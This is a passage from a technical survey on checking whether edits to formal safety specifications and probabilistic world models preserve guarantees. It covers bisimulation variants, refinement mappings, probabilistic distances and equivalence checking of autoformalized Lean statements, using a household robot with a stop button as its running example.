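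*Ready simulation*, a useful compromise, is a simulation in which matched states must also offer the same actions. The repair to Q passes because q2 offers the same actions as before. Changing P to Q fails because q1 doesn't offer the same actions as p1. So an edit may remove one of the possible results of "start", but it can't remove an action from a state that remains.

A team whose tools compare only traces can add to the state a visible flag that records whether "stop" is available. The requirement that the flag be true after every start is then an ordinary safety property. Q has a trace that P lacks, in which the flag is false after a start. This method detects differences only in the options that the team has chosen to record.

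### Ignoring internal steps

Many edits change steps that nobody outside the system can see. Suppose a new version of P writes to a log after "start" and before it offers "continue" and "stop". Under ordinary bisimulation, the new version differs from P because P has no step to match the logging.

*Branching bisimulation* deals with this by giving all internal steps the same label, τ (the Greek letter tau). If two states match and one of them takes a step, there are two acceptable replies:

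- If the step was internal, the other state may stay where it is, provided that it matches the new state too.
- Otherwise, or if it prefers to move, the other system may take any number of internal steps and then copy the step. The state just before the copied step must still match the original one, and the resulting states must match each other.

The logging step passes this test because both "continue" and "stop" are still available after it. Suppose instead that the robot makes an internal choice after "start" and then offers only "continue" or only "stop". That choice removes an option, so the states before and after it don't match, and branching bisimulation still distinguishes this version from P.

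If the robot can write to its log again and again before offering "stop", branching bisimulation treats it as equivalent to P, on the assumption that the robot eventually leaves this internal loop. That assumption is often reasonable. For example, a radio link may lose a message any number of times but eventually deliver it. For a stop button, engineers would probably want *divergence-sensitive* branching bisimulation, which also distinguishes systems that can take internal steps forever from those that can't.

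Groote and de Vink describe a case where endless repetition was a real fault. A protocol in Andrew Tanenbaum's textbook on computer networks could keep resending data that the other side would never acknowledge. The bug went unnoticed through a decade of implementations because it occurred only when a message was lost at exactly the wrong moment, and traffic in the opposite direction could release the system. After correcting it, Groote and several colleagues set out to prove the protocol branching bisimilar to a simple queue that holds twice as many messages as the protocol's window. They published the final proof 14 years after they first looked at the problem. They eventually succeeded by proving that an intermediate version with unlimited message numbers was equivalent to the queue, then that the real protocol was equivalent to the intermediate version.

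In languages that describe states instead of actions, a step that changes nothing visible is a *stuttering* step. If a new version of the robot updates a hidden timer between changes of speed, an observer sees the same speed several times in a row. Stuttering equivalence ignores these repetitions. A reviewer who uses it has to avoid requirements about "the next state", since an extra invisible step can change whether they hold.

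### Refinement mappings

Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport developed a way to prove refinement without exploring every sequence of steps. A *refinement mapping* is a function f that assigns a state of the old version to each state of the new one. It must satisfy three conditions:

1. f takes every initial state of the new version to an initial state of the old one.
2. If the new version can step from s to s′, then the old version can step from f(s) to f(s′), or else f(s) and f(s′) are the same state.
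3. f leaves everything visible unchanged.

When these conditions hold, the mapping turns every behaviour of the new version into one that the old version permits, apart from stuttering. *Compositional Model Checking of Consensus Protocols Specified in TLA+ via Interaction-Preserving Abstraction* (2022) uses such mappings to relate detailed protocols to simpler ones. Requirements that something eventually happens need a further condition on infinite behaviours.

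For the edit from P to Q, a mapping takes q0 to p0, both q1 and q2 to p1, and the final states of Q to the corresponding ones in P. Every step of Q then becomes a step of P. No such mapping exists from P to Q, because it would have to send p1 to q1 or q2, each of which lacks one of p1's steps. P still refines Q under trace inclusion, because every trace of P is also a trace of Q.

The choice between "continue" and "stop" happens earlier in Q than in P. *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (2017) addresses this problem with a *prophecy variable*, which predicts what the system will do next. When P starts, the variable takes the value "will continue" or "will stop". This splits p1 into two states, which map to q1 and q2. The engineer must show that the variable never rules out a behaviour that P allowed before. A *history variable* solves the reverse problem, in which the old version stores information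 about past events for longer than it needs to.

Abadi and Lamport proved that, under certain conditions, adding such variables always makes a mapping possible. Some of these conditions limit the system to finitely many choices. *Eternity variables to prove simulation of specifications* introduces another kind of variable that does not require those limits.

Refinement mappings suit systems whose internal timing of choices doesn't matter. Groote and de Vink give the example of atomic registers, a kind of shared memory, whose correct implementations are generally not bisimilar to their specifications. But the change from P to Q would pass a refinement proof unless the visible state included whether "stop" was available.

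### Separating the robot's choices from a person's

Traces, simulation and bisimulation don't distinguish between the actions a system chooses and the actions its environment chooses. For example, a robot may decide when to start and whether to continue, while a person presses the stop button. A safe new version of the robot's specification should accept every button press that the old one accepted, but it doesn't have to allow every action the robot could choose under the old one.

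*Alternating simulation*, which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger, Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi introduced in 1998, compares the two versions in a different direction for each kind of action. The old version must be able to copy every action the new version chooses for itself, and the new version must be able to copy every response the old one gives to its surroundings.

Alternating simulation reverses the earlier result for P and Q. Under ordinary simulation, Q refines P. Under alternating simulation, Q does not refine P, because q1 ignores a button press that p1 would accept, but P does refine Q. When P moves to p1, Q can move to q1, which copies "continue", and p1 may also accept the stop button.

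A new version may therefore add buttons, which creates a new risk. For example, an edit might add an "override" button that lets the robot pass people at full speed. Because the old version has no such button, alternating simulation places no limits on what happens after someone presses it. As with open-world readings, a reviewer has to check separately what each new input allows.

### What current tools can handle

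mCRL2 is an open-source toolset, developed mainly at Eindhoven University of Technology, for analysing systems that communicate. Its comparison program takes two transition systems and a relation, such as trace equivalence, ready simulation or branching bisimulation, and reports whether the relation holds. If it doesn't, the program can return a trace or, for ordinary bisimulation, a separating formula. CADP, a similar toolset from Grenoble, can compare systems while it is still generating their states, so it may find a difference without building either system in full. Groote and de Vink note that CADP is free only for education and research, while companies may also use mCRL2 without charge.

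The main obstacle is the number of states, which multiplies when components are combined. Ten robots with ten states each have 10 billion joint states. According to Groote and de Vink, this is about the largest number that mCRL2 can generate and reduce one by one. For some models, the tool can generate more than 100,000 states a second. At that rate, generating 10 billion would take roughly a day.

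Merging a system's equivalent states often makes it much smaller. Jansen and colleagues tested their method for branching bisimulation on 34 systems. A model of six lifts shrank from about 6 million states to 1,699. The largest system, another FireWire model, shrank from 127 million to 160,258. This reduction took roughly 20 minutes and 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with 25 hours for an older method.

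Engineers can also reduce the components individually before combining them. Lang, Mateescu and Mazzanti (2019) explain that this doesn't affect whether a property holds if the property uses only operators that ignore internal steps and the reduction preserves divergence.

Another approach is to guess a suitable grouping of states and have a solver check it. *Branching Bisimulation Learning* (2025) compares a method of this kind with nuXmv, a program that checks properties of finite models. On one benchmark, nuXmv took 0.08 seconds for 512 states and 110 seconds for 32,768, and timed out at 131,072. The paper lists a single time for the learning method, about 1.8 seconds.

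### Turning a comparison into a property of one model

A team can also compare two versions with a tool that checks only one model at a time, by merging the versions into one model. Arcaini, Gargantini and Riccobene do this for NuSMV, nuXmv's predecessor, in *Equivalence checking for NuSMV specifications*. Their merged model contains two copies of each variable that the edit changed and one copy of any other variable that these depend on.

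One example is a clock that shows the hour and whether it is morning or afternoon. The original specification sets the label to AM if the hour is below 12, and otherwise to PM if the hour is at least 11. The edited version changes "at least 11" to "more than 11". This has no effect, because the first condition already covers 11.

The merged model has one hour and two labels. For each of the 48 combinations of an hour and a label, NuSMV checks the property that whenever the two versions agree and either could have these values next, both could have them next in the same step. All 48 properties held, and a similar check of the initial states found no difference. The number of properties grows quickly with the number of variables. Arcaini and colleagues left out the clock's 12-hour display, which doesn't affect the label. Including it would have raised the combinations to 576.

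This method assumes that the values of the variables identify each state completely. In that case, two systems with the same traces are always bisimilar. P and Q can have the same traces without being bisimilar only because an observer who sees "start" can't tell whether Q is in q1 or q2.

When some of the state is hidden, a program can translate the comparison into a system of equations with one true-or-false unknown for each pair of states. Let X(s, t) mean that s and t match. For the initial states of P and Q, the equation is

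X(p0, q0) = (X(p1, q1) or X(p1, q2)) and X(p1, q1) and X(p1, q2)

The part in brackets requires Q to copy P's only "start", and the rest requires P to copy both of Q's. X(p1, q1) is false because q1 can't stop, so X(p0, q0) is false too. If the systems contain loops, the equations may be circular. The solver then treats all pairs as matching until an equation makes one false.

mCRL2 and CADP both use equations of this kind. Groote and de Vink report that mCRL2's symbolic solvers, which handle many unknowns at once, have succeeded on real systems with well over 10⁵⁰ of them. That figure concerns checks of properties, and a comparison may be harder because it needs an unknown for every pair of states.

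## Comparing probabilistic world models

Most world models include probabilities, because nobody can predict exactly what people, floors and sensors will do. Editing one of these probabilities can change which controllers pass verification, even if the safety specification stays the same.

### A small change to a hazard

Suppose the household robot's specification includes this rule:

*the probability of harming someone within 10,000 steps is at most 0.10*

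According to the world model, the robot's controller has the same small chance h, called the *hazard*, of harming someone at every step. The probability that the robot harms no one in 10,000 steps is (1 − h)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the probability that it harms someone is 1 − (1 − h)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

| Hazard per step | Harm within 10,000 steps | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000011 | 0.104 | fails |
| 0.000010 | 0.095 | passes |

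If an engineer changes 0.000011 to 0.000010 in the world model, the verifier will therefore accept a controller that it used to reject. The controller is the same, and a comparison of the two specifications would find no difference.

Whoever made the edit may have acted in good faith. To estimate a hazard of this size to within 10%, with 95% confidence, a team would need to observe about 380 harmful events in 38 million steps, and nobody would run that test on real people. The figure probably comes from simulations or counts of near misses, and two careful engineers could easily arrive at different values.

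### Exact equivalence

The three relations between world models in Dalrymple's 2024 call were exact simulation, containment and bounded distance.

The standard exact relation for probabilistic systems is *probabilistic bisimulation*, from Larsen and Skou (1989), *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)*. It applies to Markov chains whose states have labels, such as "working" or "harm". It sorts the states into groups so that any two states in the same group have the same label and the same probability of moving into each group.

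With a fixed controller, each version of the hazard model is a chain with two states, "working" and "harm", and it never leaves "harm" after entering it. The two harm states can share a group, but the two working states can't, because one moves to "harm" with probability 0.000011 and the other with probability 0.000010. Any difference between these probabilities, however small, would prevent the working states from being bisimilar.

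Shifting probability between states in the same group doesn't affect whether two versions are bisimilar. Suppose the robot parks in the kitchen or the hall with probability 0.5 each, and an edit changes the probabilities to 0.48 and 0.52. If the robot behaves the same way in both rooms and the labels don't include the room, the two parked states are in the same group. The probability of moving into that group is 1 before and after the edit, so the versions are bisimilar.

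Two models stop being probabilistically bisimilar if the probability of moving from one group of states to another changes at all, even if the change makes the model more accurate. In *Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distances*, van Breugel (2017) imagines a coin that lands heads 485,421 times in a million flips, and models it with a probability of 0.48. After 100 million flips, he refines the figure to 0.485, and the refined model isn't bisimilar to the first. Probabilistic bisimulation is useful for checking that a reorganised model still means the same thing, but under it every update to an estimate counts as a difference.

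### Widening and narrowing a range

If nobody knows the hazard exactly, the world model can give a range for it and return a set of probability distributions instead of one. Dalrymple suggests *credal sets* as a baseline. These are convex sets of distributions, so a credal set that contains two distributions also contains every mixture of them. The programme's 2026 thesis keeps this aim. Ammann wants a modelling language that can express both Bayesian uncertainty, where a modeller can assign probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can.

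Suppose the old model puts the hazard between 0.000008 and 0.000011. The verifier has to assume the worst value in the range.

| Range of hazards | Worst case within 10,000 steps | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000008 to 0.000011 (old) | 0.104 | fails |
| 0.000008 to 0.000013 (wider) | 0.122 | fails |
| 0.000008 to 0.000010 (narrower) | 0.095 | passes |
| 0.000007 to 0.000010 (shifted) | 0.095 | passes |

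An edit that only adds distributions to the set is conservative, because any controller that meets the rule for the whole new set also meets it for the old one. However, a controller already in service may not meet the rule for the new set, and existing proofs may no longer suffice.

Narrowing has the opposite effect. Every existing proof still holds, but controllers that used to fail may now pass, so whoever makes the edit should have to produce evidence that the removed distributions are really impossible. The shifted range needs the same scrutiny because, although it adds lower hazards, it also removes the highest ones, which had made the controller fail.

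This is the containment relation on Dalrymple's list, which he also calls sound abstraction. It lets engineers replace a detailed model with a simpler one. For example, a detailed model might give a hazard of 0.000010 on wet floors and 0.000002 on dry ones. A simpler model could ignore the floor and give the range from 0.000002 to 0.000010. Any proof of safety in the simple model also holds in the detailed one. The simple model is less precise because the verifier has to assume the wet-floor hazard at every step, even if floors are wet only a tenth of the time.

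Widening is conservative only under certain conditions:

- The set has to grow, or stay the same, for every state and action. If it grows for carpets and shrinks for tiles, neither model contains the other.
- The label "harm" has to keep its meaning.
- The edit may add to what the surroundings can do, but not to what the controller can do, since a new action could make new controllers possible.
- The rule has to hold for every distribution in the set. If it limited only the average harm over the set, an editor could lower the average by adding very safe possibilities.

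### Measuring how far apart two models are

Containment gives the direction of an edit but not its size. In 1990, Alessandro Giacalone, Chi-Chang Jou and Scott Smolka proposed replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a number between 0 and 1. The most widely studied such measure is the *bisimilarity distance*, which Josée Desharnais, Vineet Gupta, Radha Jagadeesan and Prakash Panangaden introduced in 1999. It is 0 exactly when two states are bisimilar.

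The definition uses a construction named after Leonid Kantorovich, which measures how much work it takes to turn one probability distribution into another. A *coupling* ω is a plan for moving the probability. It specifies how much to move from each state u in the first distribution to each state v in the second. Moving one unit from u to v costs the distance between u and v, and the Kantorovich distance is the cost of the cheapest plan. The bisimilarity distance δ between states s and t is then

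δ(s, t) = 1, if s and t have different labels

δ(s, t) = the minimum over all couplings ω of Σ ω(u, v) · δ(u, v), otherwise

Since δ appears on both sides, this is a system of equations, and the distance is its smallest solution.

For the hazard example, let w be the working state with hazard 0.000010, let w′ be the one with hazard 0.000011, and let d be the distance between them. Both models can share one harm state. The cheapest plan pairs like with like as far as possible:

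| From w | From w′ | Probability | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| harm | harm | 0.000010 | 0 |
| w | w′ | 0.999989 | d |
| w | harm | 0.000001 | 1 |

This gives d = 0.999989 · d + 0.000001, so d = 0.000001 / 0.000011 = 1/11, or about 0.09. In general, the distance is the difference between the hazards divided by the larger hazard. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) gives a result of the same form for two coins, each tossed until it lands on tails. If one coin lands on tails with probability 0.5 and the other with 0.5 + ε, the distance is ε / (0.5 + ε).

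If both models run side by side with their random choices coordinated as closely as possible, the distance is also the probability that their labels ever differ. Here, the model with the larger hazard has a 1 in 11 chance of reaching "harm" before the other one does.

Hennessy–Milner logic has a counterpart here too, in which formulas take values between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false. The distance between two models is the largest difference between any formula's values on them, so a single formula can serve as a witness for a lower bound on the distance. For example, the probability of harm within 95,000 steps differs by 0.035 between the two hazard models, so their distance is at least 0.035. *Constructing Witnesses for Lower Bounds on Behavioural Distances* (2025) is about how to produce such witnesses.

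### What a distance guarantees

If two states are at distance ε, their probabilities of reaching harm by any given deadline differ by at most ε. *Computing Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distances for Probabilistic Automata* (2019) cites proofs that this bound holds for all linear-time properties, which depend only on a single run of the system. A team can therefore reuse an old proof. If the proof showed that the old model's probability of harm is at most p, the new model's is at most p + ε.

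This guarantee can be too weak to help. At a hazard of 0.000010, the robot's controller has a probability of harm of 0.095, which leaves a margin of just under 0.005. The distance stays within that margin only if the hazard rises by no more than 0.5%, although the rule would still hold after a rise of 5%. The distance is large because it counts differences that appear at any time, while the rule covers only 10,000 steps.

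One remedy is to limit the error at each step. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, review several relations of this kind. The best known is *ε-bisimulation*, in which matched states have the same label, and each can copy the other's moves to matching states except for a probability of at most ε. For such states, the probability of reaching harm within k steps differs by at most

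1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

This bound has the same form as Dalrymple and colleagues' calculation for a world model that may go wrong at each step. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, show that the bound is tight, meaning no smaller bound holds for every pair of models.

Another remedy is to *discount* later steps by multiplying the distance by a number λ below 1 at each step. If the discounted distance is d, the probability of harm within k steps changes by at most d / λᵏ. The table compares these bounds for a rise in the hazard from 0.000010 to 0.000011. The last column gives the largest rise from 0.000010 that the robot's rule allows with each method.

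| Method | Bound on the change within 10,000 steps | Largest rise it could approve |
|---|---|---|
| exact calculation | 0.009 | 5.4% |
| ε-bisimulation, ε = 0.000001 | 0.010 | 4.8% |
| distance with λ = 0.9999 | 0.024 | 2.0% |
| distance without discount | 0.091 | 0.5% |

Before relying on a small discounted distance, a reviewer should check that the discount suits the deadline. With λ = 0.99, the distance is only 0.0001, but dividing it by 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to cover 10,000 steps gives a bound far above 1, which places no limit on the probability of harm within that time.

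The bound for ε-bisimulation weakens as the deadline gets longer. With ε = 0.000001, it is 0.63 after a million steps and approaches 1 after that. Without a deadline, matching each step closely may guarantee nothing. For any ε above 0, Spork and colleagues give three states that are ε-bisimilar but eventually reach a goal with probabilities 0, ½ and 1.

They also describe a way to avoid this problem for tasks that end. If every state from which harm is impossible has its own label, the probability of ever reaching harm differs between the two models by at most ε times the expected number of steps until the robot reaches harm or one of those safe states. For example, if the robot needs 500 steps on average before it parks safely or harms someone, a tolerance of 0.000001 per step changes the probability of harm by at most 0.0005 per job. Tolerances add up, so after two successive edits with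 tolerances ε₁ and ε₂, the model is within ε₁ + ε₂ of the original.

### Distances between sets

For models that return sets of distributions, Dalrymple suggests the *Hausdorff–Kantorovich distance*. This is the largest Kantorovich distance from a distribution in either set to the nearest distribution in the other set.

The edit that widened the range of hazards from 0.000008–0.000011 to 0.000008–0.000013 raised the highest hazard to 0.000002 above the old range and kept every old hazard. For a single step, the gap is 0.000002 from new to old and 0 from old to new, so the distance is 0.000002. The reverse edit, which narrows the range, would give the same distance but is more dangerous. A tool that reports both one-way gaps would be more useful, because a gap of 0 from old to new shows that the edit has removed nothing and is conservative.

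The examples so far have assumed a fixed controller. To cover all controllers at once, a tool has to compare the models action by action. In *The Behavior of Probabilistic Systems*, Bacci, Bacci and colleagues describe a distance for Markov decision processes that takes the largest difference over all actions. The distance combines the immediate reward from each action with the discounted distance between the states that may follow.

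### Small changes that make the distance jump

Suppose the hazard, the probability of harm at each step, is zero in the old world model and one in a trillion in the new one. The difference divided by the larger hazard is 1, the maximum for this measure. Over unlimited time, the probability of harm is 0 in the old model and 1 in the new one. Within 10,000 steps, though, it is only about one in a hundred million in the new model.

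The distance is therefore *discontinuous*, since it can jump when a probability changes by an arbitrarily small amount. Fatmi and colleagues point out that this is a serious drawback when the probabilities are estimates. In their example of tossing a fair coin and a slightly biased one forever, the distance between the two is 1 for any bias, because even a tiny bias eventually shows in an infinite run.

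Two states are *robustly bisimilar* if some coupling brings the two copies of the system into the very same state with probability 1. Two working states with a hazard of 0.000010 qualify, because a coupling can make them reach the shared harm state together. Two working states with no hazard don't qualify, because they stay apart forever, which gives a small error in either model unlimited time to take effect.

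Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, prove that the distance between two bisimilar states stays small under every sufficiently small change to the probabilities if and only if the states are robustly bisimilar. They extend the result to states that aren't bisimilar. A distance d does not jump under small changes to the probabilities if and only if some coupling brings the two copies into the same state with probability 1 − d.

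In one example, a state s is at distance 0.05 from both t and u. An engineer who can tolerate an error of 0.1 might analyse s and use the results for the other two. If the transition probabilities change slightly, the distance from s to t grows in proportion, but the distance from s to u jumps to 1. The results for s are therefore still good for t but not for u.

Jumps are common in some standard test models. In a 173-state model of a protocol for sending files over an unreliable connection, the distance was safe from jumps for only 8% of pairs of states. In seven other models, it was safe for every pair. The test doesn't measure how far a distance can jump, which Fatmi and colleagues plan to work on next. The test also allows for changes that make impossible moves possible, so some jumps may not matter in practice, for example if they depend on a collision that a physical barrier rules out.

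The problem also affects tools that merge bisimilar states to make a model smaller. In 2025, Fatmi and colleagues tested this on a 5,192-state version of the file-transfer model. Merging all bisimilar states left 16 states, while merging only robustly bisimilar ones left 2,765. Any conclusion from the 16-state model may depend on the original probabilities being exactly right.

For a rule with a deadline, such as the robot's limit for 10,000 steps, a team can avoid these jumps with a per-step tolerance or a discounted distance. The discounted distance between a hazard of zero and a hazard of one in a trillion is close to zero.

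### The cost of computing distances

Checking exact bisimilarity is fast, even for large models. The probabilistic model checker PRISM took 0.19 seconds to find the bisimilar states in a 111,294-state model of an anonymous communication protocol. Finding the robustly bisimilar states took 49 minutes.

Computing distances takes much more work. Bacci and colleagues report that linear programming can compute the bisimilarity distance for Markov chains in polynomial time. *On-the-Fly Computation of Bisimilarity Distances* (2017) gives a linear program of polynomial size for the discounted distance in continuous-time models. In practice, an iterative method is usually faster. It starts with any coupling for each pair of states and keeps replacing couplings that aren't optimal with ones that give a lower expected distance, until no replacement helps. If the user needs the distance for only a few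 pairs, this method can ignore the parts of the model that don't affect them.

In Fatmi and colleagues' 2026 tests, computing all the distances took 156 seconds for one model with 143 states and one second for another with 147. Memory was the main limit, and no model in their results had more than 173 states. Checking for jumps usually took no longer than computing the distances. Other programs have handled some models with thousands of states, but a world model of a whole household could easily have millions.

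Comparing models is harder in theory when they include choices as well as chance. For one measure of distance between such models, the problem lies in both NP and co-NP, which means a program can check evidence for either answer in polynomial time, but nobody has shown that it can find the answer that quickly. The algorithm in *Computing Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distances for Probabilistic Automata* takes exponential time in the worst case, but in practice it is competitive with other methods.

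A weaker relation isn't necessarily easier to check. Bacci and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to compute a distance based only on the probabilities of linear-time properties. Spork and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether small changes to the probabilities could make two models exactly bisimilar.

For one controller and one rule, rerunning the verifier on the new model may be simpler than computing a distance. A distance is more useful when many proofs depend on the same world model, because one comparison can show which proofs have enough margin to still hold after the edit.

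### Continuous time and continuous quantities

Some world models have no fixed time steps. In a *continuous-time* Markov chain, each possible move has a rate, and the system waits a random time before moving. In *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, Spork, Baier and colleagues (2025) show that the absolute change in a rate can be a poor measure of an edit's effect. In their example, one edit raises a rate from 10 to 11, which changes that move's probability from 1/2 to 11/21. Another changes a slower rate by no more than 1 but reduces a move's probability from 1/2 to 1/21. A relation that limits only the absolute change in rates treats these edits alike. Spork and colleagues therefore limit the absolute change in each probability and, separately, the relative change in how quickly the system leaves each state.

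World models also contain quantities that vary continuously, such as speed and position. Ammann wants the programme's modelling language to also handle systems with infinitely many states. Antoine Girard and George Pappas developed *approximate bisimulation* for systems with continuous quantities in the 2000s. It measures error in physical units rather than probabilities. Two states match with precision ε if their visible quantities differ by at most ε and, for every step from either state, there is a step from the other such that the resulting states also match with precision ε.

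Suppose the old model of the robot's motor gives the next speed as 0.9v + u, where v is the current speed and u is the motor command. The new model adds an unknown error of up to 0.01 at each step. If the two speeds differ by at most 0.1 now, they differ by at most 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.1 after the next step. The models therefore match with precision 0.1 forever. Proving that the robot stays at or below speed 2.9 near people in the old model is enough to show that it stays at or below 3 near people in the new one.

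Girard and Pappas prove such bounds with a *bisimulation function*, which gives each pair of states a number at least as large as the gap between their visible quantities. Whenever either system moves, the other can move so that the number does not rise. In the motor example, the function is the current gap or 0.1, whichever is larger.

The method works well here because the factor 0.9 makes old errors fade. A robot's position has no such factor. If the model adds an error of up to 0.01 metres to the position at each step, and nothing corrects it, two versions could be 100 metres apart after 10,000 steps.

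When a system has both continuous quantities and probabilities, engineers often replace it with a finite grid of states. Bian and Abate show how to construct such approximations to any desired precision. A team could then compare the grids for the old and new versions and add three tolerances, one for each grid and one for the difference between the two grids. For the controller with a 0.095 probability of harm, the total would have to stay below about 0.0000005 per step, which could require a very large grid.

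## Comparing specifications in proof assistants and those written by language models

Language models now write many formal specifications, usually from a description in English. If a trusted formal version already exists, a program can compare the new version with it and perhaps prove them equivalent. If only the English description exists, someone has to decide whether the formal version means what the user intended.

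Suppose a user wants a robot that "slows down near people". One model writes "if near, then v ≤ 3", and another writes "if near, then the next speed is lower than the current one". A solver can prove that these versions differ and give a witness, such as a robot that passes someone at a steady speed of 2. It can't determine which version, if either, the user wanted.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, define a formal version as correct if the set of behaviours it permits equals the set the user intends. Only the user knows the intended set, so no program can check that the two are equal. Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, separate the real criterion, that two texts mean the same thing, from a *validation criterion*, which a computer can check in its place.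 A specification that passes such a check probably matches the user's intent, but the check doesn't prove it.

### Equality and equivalence in Lean

Lean, the proof assistant in which Torlak verified SymCert, has a built-in notion of sameness. Two expressions are *definitionally equal* if Lean's kernel can reduce them to the same expression by unfolding definitions and calculating. If a file defines "limit" as 3, then "v ≤ limit" and "v ≤ 3" are definitionally equal. So are "v < 4" and "v + 1 ≤ 4" for natural numbers, because Lean defines "a < b" as "a + 1 ≤ b". The user doesn't have to prove that the expressions are equal.

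Definitional equality misses many harmless edits. For example, "v < 4" and "v ≤ 3" are not definitionally equal, and nor are the robot's speed rule and its harmless rewording. To show that the two rules are equivalent, someone has to prove this statement:

∀ near v, (near → v ≤ 3) ↔ (v > 3 → ¬near)

Researchers use proofs in both directions to grade *autoformalization*, the automatic translation of informal text into a formal language. *StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called BEq (bidirectional extended definitional equivalence), under which two statements are equivalent if each can be derived from the other with a restricted set of proof methods.

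To run the check, Wu and colleagues give Lean the first statement with the placeholder "sorry" in place of a proof, so that Lean treats it as true. They then run the search command "exact?" on the second statement and confirm that any proof it finds uses the first. They repeat the check with the statements swapped.

By this measure, their larger model's translations matched the human-written statements on 40.5% of the problems in one benchmark and 26.7% in another. These scores are probably too low, because a correct translation counts as wrong whenever the simple search fails to find a proof. But many translations really are wrong. In one problem, a shopper needs at least 550 doughnuts, which are sold by the dozen for $7.49. An older model translated the price as $7.49 per doughnut, which would raise the minimum cost from $344.54 to more than $4,000.

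### Why any two proved theorems are equivalent

A stronger prover would find more of the correct matches, but it would also find proofs that connect unrelated statements. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*, give an extreme example:

1 + 1 = 2 if and only if Fermat's Last Theorem is true

Both sides now have proofs in Lean. To prove that the left side implies the right, a prover can ignore the left side and prove the right, which is Fermat's Last Theorem. The same method proves the converse. The two statements are logically equivalent, although nobody would accept one as a translation of the other.

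A theorem is either true or false, so all true theorems are logically equivalent. The robot's speed rule doesn't have this problem, because it is true in some states and false in others, so a comparison can look for a state where two versions disagree.

Suppose a team's controller never drives a robot faster than speed 2, and the team has proved that the robot never passes a person faster than 3. An edit changes the 3 to an 8. Both theorems are true, so comparing them will show that they are equivalent. The team should instead compare the rules inside the theorems, because the new rule permits a robot to pass someone at speed 8.

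### Structure-aware equivalence

For translations, Yu and colleagues propose a relation that is stricter than logical equivalence but still allows some rewording. A program puts each statement into a standard form that separates its variables, assumptions and conclusion. It then tries to pair the variables of one statement with those of the other. Paired variables must have matching types, and a "for every" variable can't pair with a "there is" variable. The same pairing must make the two sets of assumptions equivalent and the two conclusions equivalent.

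The statement "if x > 0, then x + y > 0" matches "if b > 0, then a + b > 0" when x pairs with b and y with a. Statements without assumptions have to match more closely, with the same relations between equal quantities, though the sides may be swapped. "1 + 1 = 2" can't match Fermat's Last Theorem, because it has no variables to pair with the theorem's.

Yu and colleagues' program, ACE, can return three verdicts:

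- *Certified equivalent*: Lean has checked a proof that some pairing works.
- *Certified inequivalent*: the program has ruled out every permitted pairing, either from the structure of the statements or with proofs that Lean has checked.
- *Inconclusive*: the program stopped before settling the question.

Yu and colleagues tested ACE on ProofNetVerif, a collection of formal statements paired with trusted references. Human annotators had labelled 1,127 of the pairs equivalent and 2,236 inequivalent. With help from GPT-6 Astra, Yu and colleagues reviewed the equivalent pairs, asking whether the same English sentence could faithfully describe both statements. They agreed with the label for 787 pairs and disagreed for 340. In one disputed pair, both statements express the same fact about odd numbers, but one covers only natural numbers and the other covers all integers.

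The table shows how often each method accepted a pair as equivalent. BEq+ is a version of BEq that tries a fixed sequence of proof methods. LeanScorer uses a language model to score how well a formal statement matches the English, without using a reference.

| Method | Agreed equivalent (787) | Disputed (340) | Labelled inequivalent (2,236) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE with GPT-5.6 Luna | 58.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
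| BEq+ | 60.7% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| BEq+ with GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.9% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| LeanScorer with GPT-5.6 Luna | 81.4% | 43.8% | 5.1% |

With a stronger prover added, BEq+ recognised more good translations, but it also accepted 16 inequivalent pairs, up from two.

Yu and colleagues also built two sets of 50 pairs of statements to expose particular weaknesses. In the first set, the two statements in each pair are unrelated but provably equivalent. BEq+ accepted 94% to 96% of these pairs, LeanScorer accepted 4%, and ACE accepted none. In the second set, the statements in each pair differ by a small change that affects the meaning, such as restricting a theorem about all groups to commutative ones. LeanScorer accepted 42% of these pairs. ACE accepted none; it certified 74% as inequivalent and was inconclusive on the rest.

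ACE's main weakness is that it certified about 32% of the agreed equivalent pairs as inequivalent. For example, it rejected a pair in which one statement uses the term "nilpotent" for x and the other uses its definition, that some power of x is zero. The certificate shows only that two statements differ in structure, but readers could easily think it shows a difference in meaning.

By the same standard, "if near, then v ≤ 3" and "if v > 3, then not near" are not equivalent, because the assumption and conclusion are swapped. That strictness may be useful for grading translations, but comparing the permitted behaviours is still better for checking an edit to a safety rule.

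### Testing a specification against intent

Comparing a specification with a human-written reference is reliable only if the reference is correct. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis that found mistakes in 10% of the expert-written specifications in one benchmark, and reports errors or ambiguities in another 18% from its own review.

VeriEquivBench evaluates specifications without comparing them to reference specifications. It contains 2,389 programming problems, for which a model writes both a program and a specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier checks that the program satisfies the specification, then that the specification permits only the results the program produces. Suppose a program returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, but its specification requires only that the result be at least a. For a = 1 and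 b = 5, the specification also permits the answer 1, so it fails the second check.

A program and a specification can pass both checks and still reflect the same misunderstanding of the problem. Zeng and colleagues therefore add a step in which a model translates the specification back into English for the user to confirm. In their experiments, another language model did the confirming instead of a user. Claude 4 Sonnet, which solved about 76% of an easier benchmark, solved none of their problems even with four attempts at each. That result is from 2025, and newer models are much better at writing verified programs.

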